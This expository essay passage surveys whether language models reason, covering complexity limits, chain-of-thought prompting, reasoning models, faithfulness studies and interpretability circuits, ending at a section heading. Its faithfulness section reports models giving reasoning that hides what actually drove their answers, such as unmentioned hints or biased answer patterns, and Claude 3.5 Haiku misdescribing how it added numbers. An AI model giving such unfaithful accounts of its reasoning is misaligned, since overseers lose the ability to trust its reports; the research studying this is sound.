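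Most theorists expect TC0 and NC1 to be different, but as of November 2026 nobody appears to have proved it. AI systems settled many old problems in complexity theory that autumn, and this one could easily have been among them. But the theoretical computer science part of *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue that runs to 7 October, lists forty groups of results, and none separates TC0 from NC1. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), from November, still treats the separation as an assumption.

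With four cups, the problem is in TC0, because the rearrangements of four things form a soluble group, and those of five things do not. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* puts the cups at the top of a scale of difficulty that can be described with variables in a computer program. The easiest case is a variable that gets a value once and keeps it. Next is a variable that the program can overwrite, then one that it updates from its own old value, as in x = x + 5, and finally two variables that swap values. So a single pass can follow quite a lot of what happens in a text, and only the last kind of change is thought to be beyond every transformer of fixed depth.

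### What trained models manage

These theorems are about whether suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on the five-item problem, with arbitrary rearrangements in place of swaps. The models learned the task well with written steps, but without them they mostly got about 20% right, the rate expected from guessing a number from one to five.

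Written steps also give a model more information during training, which might explain the improvement. To check, the researchers trained another version to predict the same intermediate results while reading the input, but did not let it read them back. It still could not do the cup task well. The extra information was enough for even shallow networks to add up numbers and take the remainder after division by seven, a task in TC0, as long as the lists were not too long. These results closely match the theory that a model needs to read its earlier results back in to track the cups.

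Larger models have the same problem. On the state-tracking benchmark of November 2026, which has lists of up to 64,000 changes, leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well when variables had fixed or overwritten values. When variables depended on their own old values or swapped values, the models did much worse on longer lists, and they scored close to zero on the hardest problems. A model that writes enough steps could in principle solve all of these problems, but its weights would have to implement the right procedure, and it would have to carry out that procedure thousands of times without a mistake.

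### Running the same layers again

Intermediate steps help because they carry results from the top of the network back to the bottom, which doesn't require words. In a transformer, a position can draw on earlier positions, but each layer can use only what lower layers computed at those positions. Only the token that the program picks carries a result from the last layer back to the first. Each token carries little information, at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000, but the model can repeat the process many times.

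Other networks do this without text. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* discusses recurrent designs, which pass a table of numbers from one token to the next. Some of these can in theory track the five cups in a single reading. Vision networks can run in a loop too. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues trained convolutional networks on pictures of small mazes, then got them to solve larger mazes by applying the same layers more times. Many image generators also run one network dozens of times, each time on the previous run's picture.

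So a loop is a way of using a network, and engineers can add one or leave it out. Loops are more practical with language models because a model's output is text, which it can take as input, whereas AlexNet takes only images and cannot use its own label "leopard". Language models also learn from text that contains many worked solutions, in which people wrote down the kind of intermediate results that are useful to read back.

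Running a model's layers in a loop does not guarantee that it learns a good procedure either. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) reports an experiment in which transformers tracked the order of five items through a list of rearrangements. Ordinary transformers with two and six layers tracked at most 14.4% of lists of 40 rearrangements without error. A transformer whose layers ran once for each rearrangement, with no text in between, tracked 68.2% of those lists correctly but none of the lists of 1,000. It had enough steps, but it had learned to do each one slightly wrong.

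### From worked examples to reasoning models

People started getting language models to write out steps before most of this theory existed. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues at Google put a few worked examples before each question. In one, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. An ordinary example would give only the answer, but theirs also showed that two cans of three make six balls and that five plus six is eleven. With such examples, the score of Google's largest model at the time rose from about 18% to 57% on a set of school maths problems, with no change to its weights. The method helped only large models, because small ones wrote fluent steps that made no sense.

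The same year, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that models also improved if the prompt simply ended with "Let's think step by step." On one set of arithmetic problems, this raised accuracy from about 18% to 79%. Li and colleagues mention that worked examples help even when their steps are incorrect. Something about laying out an answer in steps was therefore useful apart from the information in the examples.

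According to *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026), researchers next trained models on whether their intermediate steps were right. They then used reinforcement learning, which encouraged models to write more and more before answering. OpenAI introduced o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. On problems from that year's AIME, an American contest for strong school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's older model GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that o1 improved with both more reinforcement learning and more time to write before answering.

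OpenAI kept o1's full chain of thought hidden. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 with its chain of thought visible, along with the weights and a description of the training. DeepSeek made an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. The training rewarded correct final answers and the required layout, but did not grade the steps in between. During training, R1-Zero's score on the same contest rose from 15.6% to 71%, its answers became much longer, and it began to stop partway through a solution and reconsider.

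R1-Zero's text was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on some readable examples and later rewarded it for staying in one language, though this reward made it slightly worse at the problems. So the text that best helps a model reach the right answer is not quite the text that people find easiest to read. A chain of thought can also look like an explanation partly because developers trained the model to write it that way.

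### Does the text do the work?

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from each other. A chain of thought looks like this, but it is the model's reasoning only if the answer also depends on the steps. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model got to its answer.

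There is good evidence that the steps a model writes out sometimes don't reflect how it reached its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models a few multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on the next question too, and wrote plausible arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. When the question instead included a user's wrong guess, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of thirteen tasks. Reasoning models do better but still leave out some of what influenced their answers. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers added hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

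Wei and colleagues tested whether the content of the text matters or whether a longer text helps only by giving the model more forward passes. They had a model write only a row of dots before its answer, and Li and colleagues report that it did no better than when it answered directly. The theory would lead us to expect this for problems that need many steps in a row. A dot is the same whatever the last layer has computed, so it carries no result back to the first layer.

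Dots can still help with a different kind of problem. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small transformers to decide whether a list contained three items that add up to zero. A network can check the many possible triples in parallel, and each dot gives it an extra position to work at. With dots, the models solved this task perfectly. On a related task about pairs, they reached 94% accuracy with dots, about 79% when answering immediately and 95% with meaningful steps. The dots don't show a reader the computation behind the answer.

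The models learned to use the dots only when their training also included written steps that could be worked out in parallel. Training on steps that depended on each other did not help. The result shows that a model can benefit from writing text that means nothing, but because the models needed this special training, it isn't evidence that ordinary chatbots use filler words to do hidden computation.

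Computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University went further and gave models incorrect steps. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Kaya Stechly and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a trace of how a standard search algorithm had explored it, and the path. The algorithm has exact rules, so a program could check every step of the traces that the trained models wrote. These models found many more correct paths than models trained without traces, but they sometimes found a correct path after writing an invalid trace.

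Then the group gave each training maze the trace of a different maze. Models trained on these mismatched traces and models trained on the correct ones both solved roughly half of new mazes of the usual type. On one unfamiliar type of maze, the models trained on mismatched traces solved about a quarter, while the others solved only a few per cent. It seems unlikely that the models trained on mismatched traces were carrying out the search that their traces appeared to describe.

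It is unclear how far the maze result carries over to a model like R1. The maze models were small and trained only on mazes, and because a path is itself a list of moves, they had some room to work step by step even if the trace was useless. In the cups task, an error in one row would carry into the next, which depends on it. I would not expect swapped traces to help there, but it would be useful to test this. The maze result mainly shows that when a model improves by writing steps, we can't assume that the steps are correct and that the model is following them.

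In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, a 2025 paper, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues altered individual steps in the text written by large models and measured how much the model's confidence in its answer changed. On AIME problems, only about 2.3% of the steps written by one Qwen model had a large effect by this measure. Many of the others had almost no effect, including some passages in which the model appeared to check its own work.

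*Thought Anchors*, from the same year, by Paul Bogdan and colleagues, found that some sentences in a model's solution largely determine its final answer. They cut off a solution just before a given sentence and had the model continue from there a hundred times. To measure how much that sentence changed the final answer, they compared the continuations in which the model wrote a similar sentence with those in which it wrote a different one. In the sentences that mattered most, the model was usually making a plan or going back on an earlier one. Routine calculations mattered less.

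One of their examples asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 5 × 4 = 20, but 6 is 0110 in binary, and the leading zero of the whole number doesn't count. The model was likely to answer 20 until it wrote a sentence proposing to convert the number to decimal first. The conversion gives 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹ and so has 19 binary digits. After writing that sentence, the model was much more likely to get the right answer.

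The two findings are compatible, because a few sentences can have a large effect on the answer while most have little. The methods also measure different things. If a model works something out early and repeats it later, altering the early sentence may not change the answer, because the model can read the later one. Yet without the early sentence, there might have been nothing to repeat. Zhao's test therefore probably misses some steps that the model needed to reach its answer, while the *Thought Anchors* method detects them.

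The theory gives a further reason to expect mixed results. When one forward pass is enough to answer a question, the text can be unnecessary, or can even justify an answer reached for other reasons, as it did in Turpin's multiple-choice questions. When a problem needs more sequential steps than the model has layers, some of the intermediate results have to pass through the text. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) examines when a transformer can succeed without its chain of thought, and we would need to know this for a given problem before drawing conclusions from an unfaithful answer. Even when the text is needed, the theory does not require it to mean to the model what it means to us. A model could keep track of the cups by writing 120 different animal names, one for each arrangement, and the proof would still hold.

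### Approximate retrieval

In his 2023 essay *Can LLMs Really Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati attributed all this to "approximate retrieval" rather than reasoning. A database returns exactly what it stores, while a language model puts together something similar to what it has seen, with no guarantee that it is correct. When a model solves a problem, people may take this for reasoning because they don't know how much of the solution was in the training data.

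His main evidence came from a planning problem about stacking blocks. GPT-4 solved about a third of these problems, but almost none once his group replaced the words for the blocks and actions with unrelated ones, leaving the logic unchanged. GPT-4 seemed to be retrieving answers by familiar wording. But in 2024 his group tested an early version of o1, which solved about 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the disguised ones. The wording still made a large difference, but a model that solves half of the disguised problems is not relying on familiar wording alone.

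Sébastien Bubeck takes roughly the opposite view, that models reason much as people do. He led an early study of GPT-4 at Microsoft and later moved to OpenAI. Millière and Buckner cite that study for the suggestion that language models show "sparks of artificial general intelligence". In the study, GPT-4 gave the right value for expressions such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 only 58% of the time, even though the numbers all had one digit. When the researchers asked it to write out the intermediate steps, it got all of them right, even with numbers up to 40. Most people would also want to write out the steps for the larger numbers.

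Approximate retrieval explains the invalid maze traces well, and also the maths examples that helped despite their wrong steps. In both cases the model seems to have learned what a solution looks like but not the rules for producing one. Approximate retrieval explains the base-16 example less well, because there a change of plan led the model from the familiar answer to the correct one. Bubeck's view easily explains that example and the benefit of writing out arithmetic, but it has more trouble with the mazes. Unmentioned hints are less of a problem for this view than they may seem, because people also give reasons that had nothing to do with their choices. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers strongly preferred the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings, but none gave its position as the reason.

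For the cups, the two views are closer than they sound. There are ten possible swaps and 120 possible rows, so a table with 1,200 entries covers every possible step. A system that looked up the next row in this table would only be retrieving, like the LOOK-UP system for falling objects. But if it wrote down each row and looked up the next one from there, it would give the right answer for every list of swaps, including lists longer than any it had seen. *The Lagrangian Brain* contains a system much like this, which builds its table by counting the transitions in the training examples and then applies it until the list ends. Retrieving single steps in a loop is a procedure that extends to new cases. So even if Kambhampati is right about each step, it doesn't follow that the whole chain is retrieval.

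Part of the disagreement comes from the vocabulary. In 1976 the American computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized "wishful mnemonics" in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. A programmer would name part of a program UNDERSTAND and then assume, without further evidence, that it understood something. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 and seeing whether the programmer could still persuade anyone that it understood. He thought the General Problem Solver, a program from the 1950s, would have caused less excitement if it had been called the "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

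"Chain of thought" and "reasoning model" are wishful mnemonics in this sense, and Kambhampati's group prefers to say "intermediate tokens". If we give the text a meaningless name like G0034, small transformers still learn to track five items with it and guess without it, and a single sentence of it can still turn a wrong answer about binary digits into a right one. But reading a passage that begins "Wait, let me check" no longer gives us any reason to believe that it is a check.

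## What have researchers found inside the two kinds of network?

A chain of thought can mislead its reader about how a model reached an answer, so many researchers study the numbers inside the network instead. They try to find circuits, which are parts of a trained network that carry out an identifiable computation. (Complexity theorists use the same word for their networks of gates.) Once we know the circuit behind an answer, we can apply Shea's distinction directly by checking whether a step works only for particular things or follows the same procedure for anything.

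### Reading a feature, then changing it

A good language model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Millière and Buckner use this example to explain how researchers look for the cause of such behavior. Researchers start with a feature, a pattern in the network's activity that correlates with some property of the input, such as whether the subject is plural. To find one, they collect the model's vectors for many sentences and train a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish singular from plural subjects using only those vectors. If the probe also succeeds on new sentences, the vectors contain information about whether the subject is plural.

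Finding information with a probe does not show that the model uses it. A powerful enough probe could extract an animal's name from the raw pixels of a photograph, before anything has recognised the animal. A probe can also pick up the wrong property. Some probes that seemed to detect whether a statement was true did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements, so they had probably learned something correlated with truth rather than truth itself.

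To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers change the feature and watch the output. When they erased information about whether a noun was singular or plural from a model's vectors, the model got worse at matching verbs to subjects, which is good evidence that it had been using that information. Another method, called patching, runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect and copies part of its activity from one run into the other. If the output changes to fit the input that the activity came from, the copied part carried the difference. These experiments show that a feature affects the answer, but the model may also have other ways of reaching the same answer, and researchers sometimes have to set a feature to several times its normal strength before the output changes.

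### Wheels, windows and dog heads

Some of the first circuits that researchers described in detail came from image classifiers. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined InceptionV1, a classifier trained on the same ImageNet photographs as AlexNet but with more layers. One of the network's units responds to cars. It takes input from units that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels, and the weights depend on position. The unit responds more strongly when windows appear near the top of the area it covers and wheels appear near the bottom.

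The network detects dog heads with a longer circuit. Over three layers, one set of units responds to heads that face left and a mirrored set responds to heads that face right, and each set suppresses the other. A later unit responds to either kind. This surprised Olah and colleagues, because the network could have simply detected a jumble of eyes, fur and snout. They point out that the result resembles the logical operation XOR (one or the other but not both), and they found other circuits that resemble AND and OR.

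Researchers tested simpler units more thoroughly. For units that respond to curves, they generated artificial curves at many angles, rotated real photographs, and traced the weights from earlier layers. Finally, they set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their explanation of how it worked, and it behaved much like the trained one.

These circuits do more than the phrase "pattern recognition" might suggest, but each works only on specific content. The weights that combine wheels and windows into a car cannot combine anything else. The network has learned that wheels go below windows, but Olah and colleagues report no general circuit for "below" that would accept any two objects. The XOR circuit likewise works only for dog heads.

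In the layer after the car unit, however, the network spread its information about cars over several units that mostly responded to dogs. Another unit responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues called such units polysemantic (having several meanings) and suggested that the network was storing more features than it had units, which they called superposition. Because of this, many researchers believed for several years that they could not understand a network by reading its units one at a time.

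### Copying what came next last time

In language models, the best-known circuit is the induction head. A head is one of the attention operations that a layer runs in parallel. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied these heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Suppose a text contains the made-up name "Blorp Fep" and, a page later, the word "Blorp" again. If each word is one token, the circuit predicts "Fep" in two steps:

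1. In an early layer, a head at the position of "Fep" attends to the token just before it and adds to Fep's vector the information that "Blorp" came before.
2. In a later layer, a head at the second "Blorp" produces a query that matches any position marked as coming after "Blorp". It therefore attends to "Fep" and raises the probability of that token.

In general, after the sequence A B … A, the circuit predicts B. It needs at least two layers, because the second head uses the first head's output. It works on random tokens, so the model cannot be relying on having seen the pair in training.

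Olsson and colleagues connected these heads with in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt. They measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, this measure improved abruptly at about the time induction heads formed. When they changed the network's design so that the heads could form sooner, the improvement also came sooner. In small models without the usual layers between the attention operations, removing the heads eliminated most in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mainly that the heads and in-context learning appeared together. Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt have since found that when a large model learns a task from a few examples, it depends more on another kind of head, one that represents the task itself. Many of these start out as induction heads during training.

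An induction head is a very clear example of a computation that does not depend on specific content. But it only copies, like the imagined model that printed whatever followed "then", so it is not reasoning on its own. It is a useful part of a reasoning system, as a pointer is of a computer program.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have learned a direct link from Dallas to Austin, or first worked out that the state was Texas.

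The researchers trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million features, many of which they could label by looking at the texts that activated them. In this copy, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". Because the copy is imperfect, they checked the result in the real model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals, and when they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it named something that was not a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". The model therefore did use Texas as an intermediate step, alongside a direct route from Dallas to Austin.

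The two facts in this example are stored associations, each as content-specific as "Curiosity killed the cat". The process is more than an association because the result of one retrieval becomes the input to the next, and the model applies "capital of" to whichever state it finds there. The replacement worked best with other American states, and for places that weren't American states the researchers sometimes had to inject the features more strongly.

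In another experiment, researchers gave the model the beginning of a sentence about the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features were active in all three languages. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model produced a synonym of "small" in the language of the original sentence, although the synonym features had to be set to six times their usual strength. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot", and replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. The model therefore represents the operation, the word and the language separately enough that researchers can change one without changing the others.

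All of this happens in a single forward pass, before the model writes anything. Models seem to be getting better at this. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without reasoning in its chain of thought.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the first word of the second line, though the researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only at the end. These features also affected the words leading up to the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model changed those words so that the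 line could end in "habit".

The researchers then injected the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems. In 70% of cases, the next line ended with the injected word, usually with a sensible sentence leading up to it. The same intervention at other positions had no effect. This is good evidence of planning, in the limited sense that the model represents a later word and uses it to choose earlier ones. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because their method missed some features.

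Other language models vary in whether they plan ahead. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes planning circuits in some of them that are similar to Claude's. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested three families of models at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break, more easily in larger models. But when they patched this information, only Gemma-3-27B turned out to rely on it. Someone using only the probes would have concluded that all these models planned their rhymes.

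### A sum from two tables

Content-specific steps can combine into a fairly general method, as Lindsey and colleagues found when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features represented the rough sizes of the numbers and put the sum near 92. Another represented their last digits, and a learned table entry for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" gave a sum ending in 5, so together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead wrote that it had used the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

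The entry for 6 and 9 is content-specific, since it doesn't help with 7 and 8, but the model uses it in many contexts besides explicit sums. For example, the entry was active in a list of references while the model predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volumes count from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model predicted 1998. The model also used the entries for intermediate results, as in (4 + 5) × 3, where other features kept it from giving 9 as the final answer. A child who has memorised the same table also adds by looking up entries, and few of us would deny that the child is doing arithmetic.

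Not every answer may have such a tidy explanation. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. They also took the model's attention patterns as given, so the method does not explain why the model attended to particular parts of the text.

### Following a variable

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, avoided some of these difficulties by training a small transformer from scratch on one task. It read programs of 17 lines, of which these are a shortened example:

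| Line | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| b = 8 | gives b the value 8 |
| k = 3 | irrelevant here |
| q = b | gives q the value of b |
| z = q | gives z the value of q |
| #z: | asks for the value of z |

To get the answer, 8, the model has to follow the chain from z to q to b and ignore other chains. The 450,000 training programs had chains of up to four steps.

At first the model learned only that the answer was a digit, and got about 12% right. Then accuracy jumped to 56%, because the model had learned to give the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This shortcut worked because the researchers had generated the programs in a way that often started long chains on those lines. After much more training, accuracy rose to over 99.9%, wherever the answer was.

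To see what had changed, they made copies of the programs with a different starting number, say 5 instead of 8, and replaced vectors in the original run with vectors from the copy. In the example, replacing the early-layer vector at the "8" makes the model answer 5. In later layers, the same effect appears at the "b" in "q = b", then at the "q" in "z = q", and finally at the question. Attention heads had passed the number along the chain roughly one step at a time, and one head took part in both the second and third steps. The number's path was harder to trace in the longest chains.

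The model also kept names and values in separate parts of its vectors. Swapping only the part for the number changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and swapping only the part for the variable's name did so in 87%. This works like a computer's memory, in which any address can hold any value. Wu and colleagues' model is the clearest case so far of a transformer that learned a procedure that works regardless of content for a task harder than copying. But the model added this procedure to its old shortcut, which it still used whenever the answer was on the first line, so we cannot tell from its right answers to those programs whether it can follow a chain.

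This was a small model trained only on such programs. As Millière and Buckner mention, larger language models also attach something like an identification tag to things that belong together, such as a person and their country of residence. It is less clear whether these larger models use a procedure as clean as Wu's for harder problems.

### Syllogisms and what the model already knows

Geonhee Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for a logical procedure in models trained on ordinary text, mainly OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. They used syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", where the correct continuation is C. An induction head would wrongly predict B, because B followed "all A are" earlier in the text. Kim and colleagues found a circuit that moves information about the repeated middle term, B, to the end of the text and suppresses B, which leaves C as the most likely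 answer. The circuit works for different letters, so it is not tied to particular content.

When an argument uses ordinary words instead of letters, other attention heads bring in what the model has learned about the world. Millière and Buckner report that this knowledge can override the circuit when a valid conclusion is unbelievable. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could accept this as a performance error, because there is separate evidence that the circuit was interrupted.

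I am less sure that the circuit follows a logical rule in the first place. If suppressing the repeated term is all it does, it should also complete "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" with C, and that conclusion does not follow. (All cats are animals and all dogs are animals, but no cats are dogs.)

### A board that the model never saw

A model can also have an orderly representation but maintain it with many specific rules. Othello is a game in which players place black and white discs on a board and turn over the opponent's discs that lie between their own. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, and it learned to predict legal ones. The lists do not give the colours of the discs, but probes could read the state of the board from the model's vectors. When the researchers changed the vector so that a square's disc switched sides,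 the model predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that a very simple probe was enough if it sorted discs into the current player's and the opponent's, rather than into black and white.

Millière and Buckner think this meets a minimal definition of a world model, because Othello-GPT's internal states mirror the structure of the board and its success depends on them. Later work found that the model updates its internal board with what researchers called a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single consistent procedure. These heuristics are many separate rules, each about a small part of the board, which sometimes conflict and which the model adds together. One rule might cover only what happens to two particular squares after a disc lands next to them. There is no evidence that the model uses this board to try out future moves.

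A program that applied the rules of Othello would need only one procedure for turning over discs, which would work along any line of squares. Othello-GPT is more like the system that joined up measurements of falling objects with straight lines, because it combines many local pieces to get almost the same results as a general rule. So even when a representation passes an intervention test, we can't tell from the test how the network computed it, and Othello-GPT seems to have used many content-specific steps.

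### Replacing the vectors with a formula

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether the vectors in neural networks have parts, as a sentence does. If a network represented "cats chase dogs" by only adding up a vector for each word, it would represent "dogs chase cats" the same way. To tell the two sentences apart, it also needs to record who does the chasing.

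One solution dates from 1987, when Paul Smolensky, who is also one of the authors of the new work, proposed the tensor product representation. It has a vector f for each element, or filler, and a vector r for each position, or role. It multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives a grid, and adds up the grids for all the pairs. In a toy version with two fillers, cats = (1, 0) and dogs = (0, 1), and two roles, subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1), "cats chase dogs" gives this grid (leaving out the verb):

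| | Subject | Object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cats | 1 | 0 |
| dogs | 0 | 1 |

"Dogs chase cats" gives the opposite pattern of ones and zeros. McCoy and colleagues allow for the network stretching and rotating the result, so their full formula is

vector = W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where ⊗ is the multiplication just described, and W and b do the stretching, rotating and shifting. They choose the roles, and training finds the numbers that bring the formula's vectors as close as possible to the network's own. They then put the formula's vectors into the network in place of the originals and check whether it still gives the right answers. Nothing guarantees that this will work, since the formula can represent far fewer things than a network can.

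They tried it on GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, using six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. They replaced the vectors for the problem at every layer and left the instructions unchanged. On every task, accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of the original. A formula that recorded which tokens had occurred, but not their roles, did worse.

Next they edited single parts. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the term for "polite" as a description of the object and added one for "polite" as a description of the subject. The model then usually continued as if the sentence had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, an average of 90% of the edits had the intended effect. For every task except arithmetic, five of the six, the formula also worked fairly well for combinations of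 filler and role that they had left out when fitting it. That would be hard to explain if the model stored "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as two unrelated things.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account requires sentence-like parts, which many people thought vectors could not have. For these tasks, GPT-OSS's vectors come close to having them. The account also requires a built-in rule, which McCoy and colleagues do not claim to have found. They compare themselves to a biologist who describes a finished feather without explaining how it grows. They also chose the roles for each task, and the sentences and sums all followed a few templates.

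They conclude that networks approximate symbolic systems without quite being them. In one test, they trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from a language model's vector for the full stop at its end. It reconstructed 71% of complicated sentences exactly from vectors in the middle layer of GPT-OSS, and 96% from the formula's vectors, although it had never trained on those. The formula seems to be a cleaner version of a structure that is noisy in the model. They also acknowledge a puzzle, because other researchers have often found that networks handle new combinations badly, such as a word used as an object when it had occurred in training only as a subject. A network may build orderly vectors only for the kinds of combination that occurred in its training.

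### Answers and procedures in the training data

We can also test for content-specificity by checking which training documents influenced a model's answers, as Laura Ruis and colleagues did in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). If a model solves a problem by retrieving a stored answer, documents that contain the answer should have had a large influence. If it has learned a method, the important documents should be ones that show the method, and they should matter about equally when the numbers in the problem change.

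Nobody can retrain a large model millions of times, leaving out one document each time, so they used influence functions, which estimate the effect from the trained weights:

influence of document z ≈ −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here f is the log probability of the model's answer and L(z) is the loss on the document. The symbol ∇ is the list of derivatives with respect to the weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Roughly, a document is influential if training on it changes the weights in a way that makes the answer more likely.

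Ruis and colleagues approximated this for two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and 5 million of their pretraining documents. For factual questions, the answer often appeared in the most influential documents, and different questions depended on different documents. For simple mathematical problems, such as finding the slope of a line through two points, the answer hardly ever appeared there. The same documents tended to influence many problems of one type, and they often contained a formula or code for solving it.

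This counts against the view that the models had simply stored the answers. The procedures came from the training data, though, so a sceptic could say that the model retrieves a method instead of an answer. But a method that works for new numbers is non-content-specific by Shea's standard, wherever it came from, and people also learn how to find a slope from textbooks. The main weakness of this evidence is that 5 million documents are a small part of the models' training data, and the answers might have been in the rest. The problems were also easy by current standards.

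### How alike are the two inside?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew part of its argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that he and others had misread units like the one for cat faces and cars. Design flaws in InceptionV1 overloaded its later layers, and the tools of the time made the units look less coherent than they were. When he first studied the network, almost none of the units in its last layer made sense. In a network of the same size, trained on the same data but with later design improvements, 99% to 100% of the last-layer units do.

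He thinks this holds for language models too, and estimates that about 90% of their units have one main job if we count positive and negative activity separately. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to his essay, that the units in a language model are sparse and predictable and can be described briefly. Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what a unit adds to the model's output as well as what activates it, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One unit in a Llama model added "John" for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of a Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a unit added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

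A network can be hard to understand even when its individual units are readable. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many units 23 language models need for each token to predict almost as well as they do with all their units. Larger models needed a smaller share of their units but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose about twentyfold. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many units, although most of those units were related to the fact.

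If Cammarata is right, image classifiers and language models are made of similar pieces. Both build features from simpler features, and the Texas features get their activity from the Dallas features much as the car unit gets its activity from wheels and windows. So far, researchers have found procedures that are separate from their content only in language models and in small networks trained on sequences of symbols. Examples include copying any token that followed a match, following any variable to its value, and moving "polite" from one noun to another. The known circuits in InceptionV1 tie each arrangement to particular parts.

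Researchers have not studied both kinds of network equally thoroughly, and McCoy and colleagues tested no image network. But one of their results suggests that the task matters more than the network's design. They trained several kinds of small network to copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters. All of them, including plain layered networks with no attention, developed vectors that the formula fitted well. When the task was to sort the letters alphabetically, which made their original order irrelevant, a formula that ignored order also fitted well. Choosing one of 1,000 labels for a photograph rarely depends on which object is where relative to the others, so AlexNet's training did little to encourage a general way of recording this. Training a network to tell a picture of a dog chasing a cat from one of a cat chasing a dog would encourage it more.

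## Do language models fail as image classifiers did, and do people fail that way too?

Researchers found the circuits described so far mostly by studying inputs that a network handles well. They have learned at least as much from inputs that make a network fail, which they first studied in image classifiers.

### A school bus labelled as an ostrich

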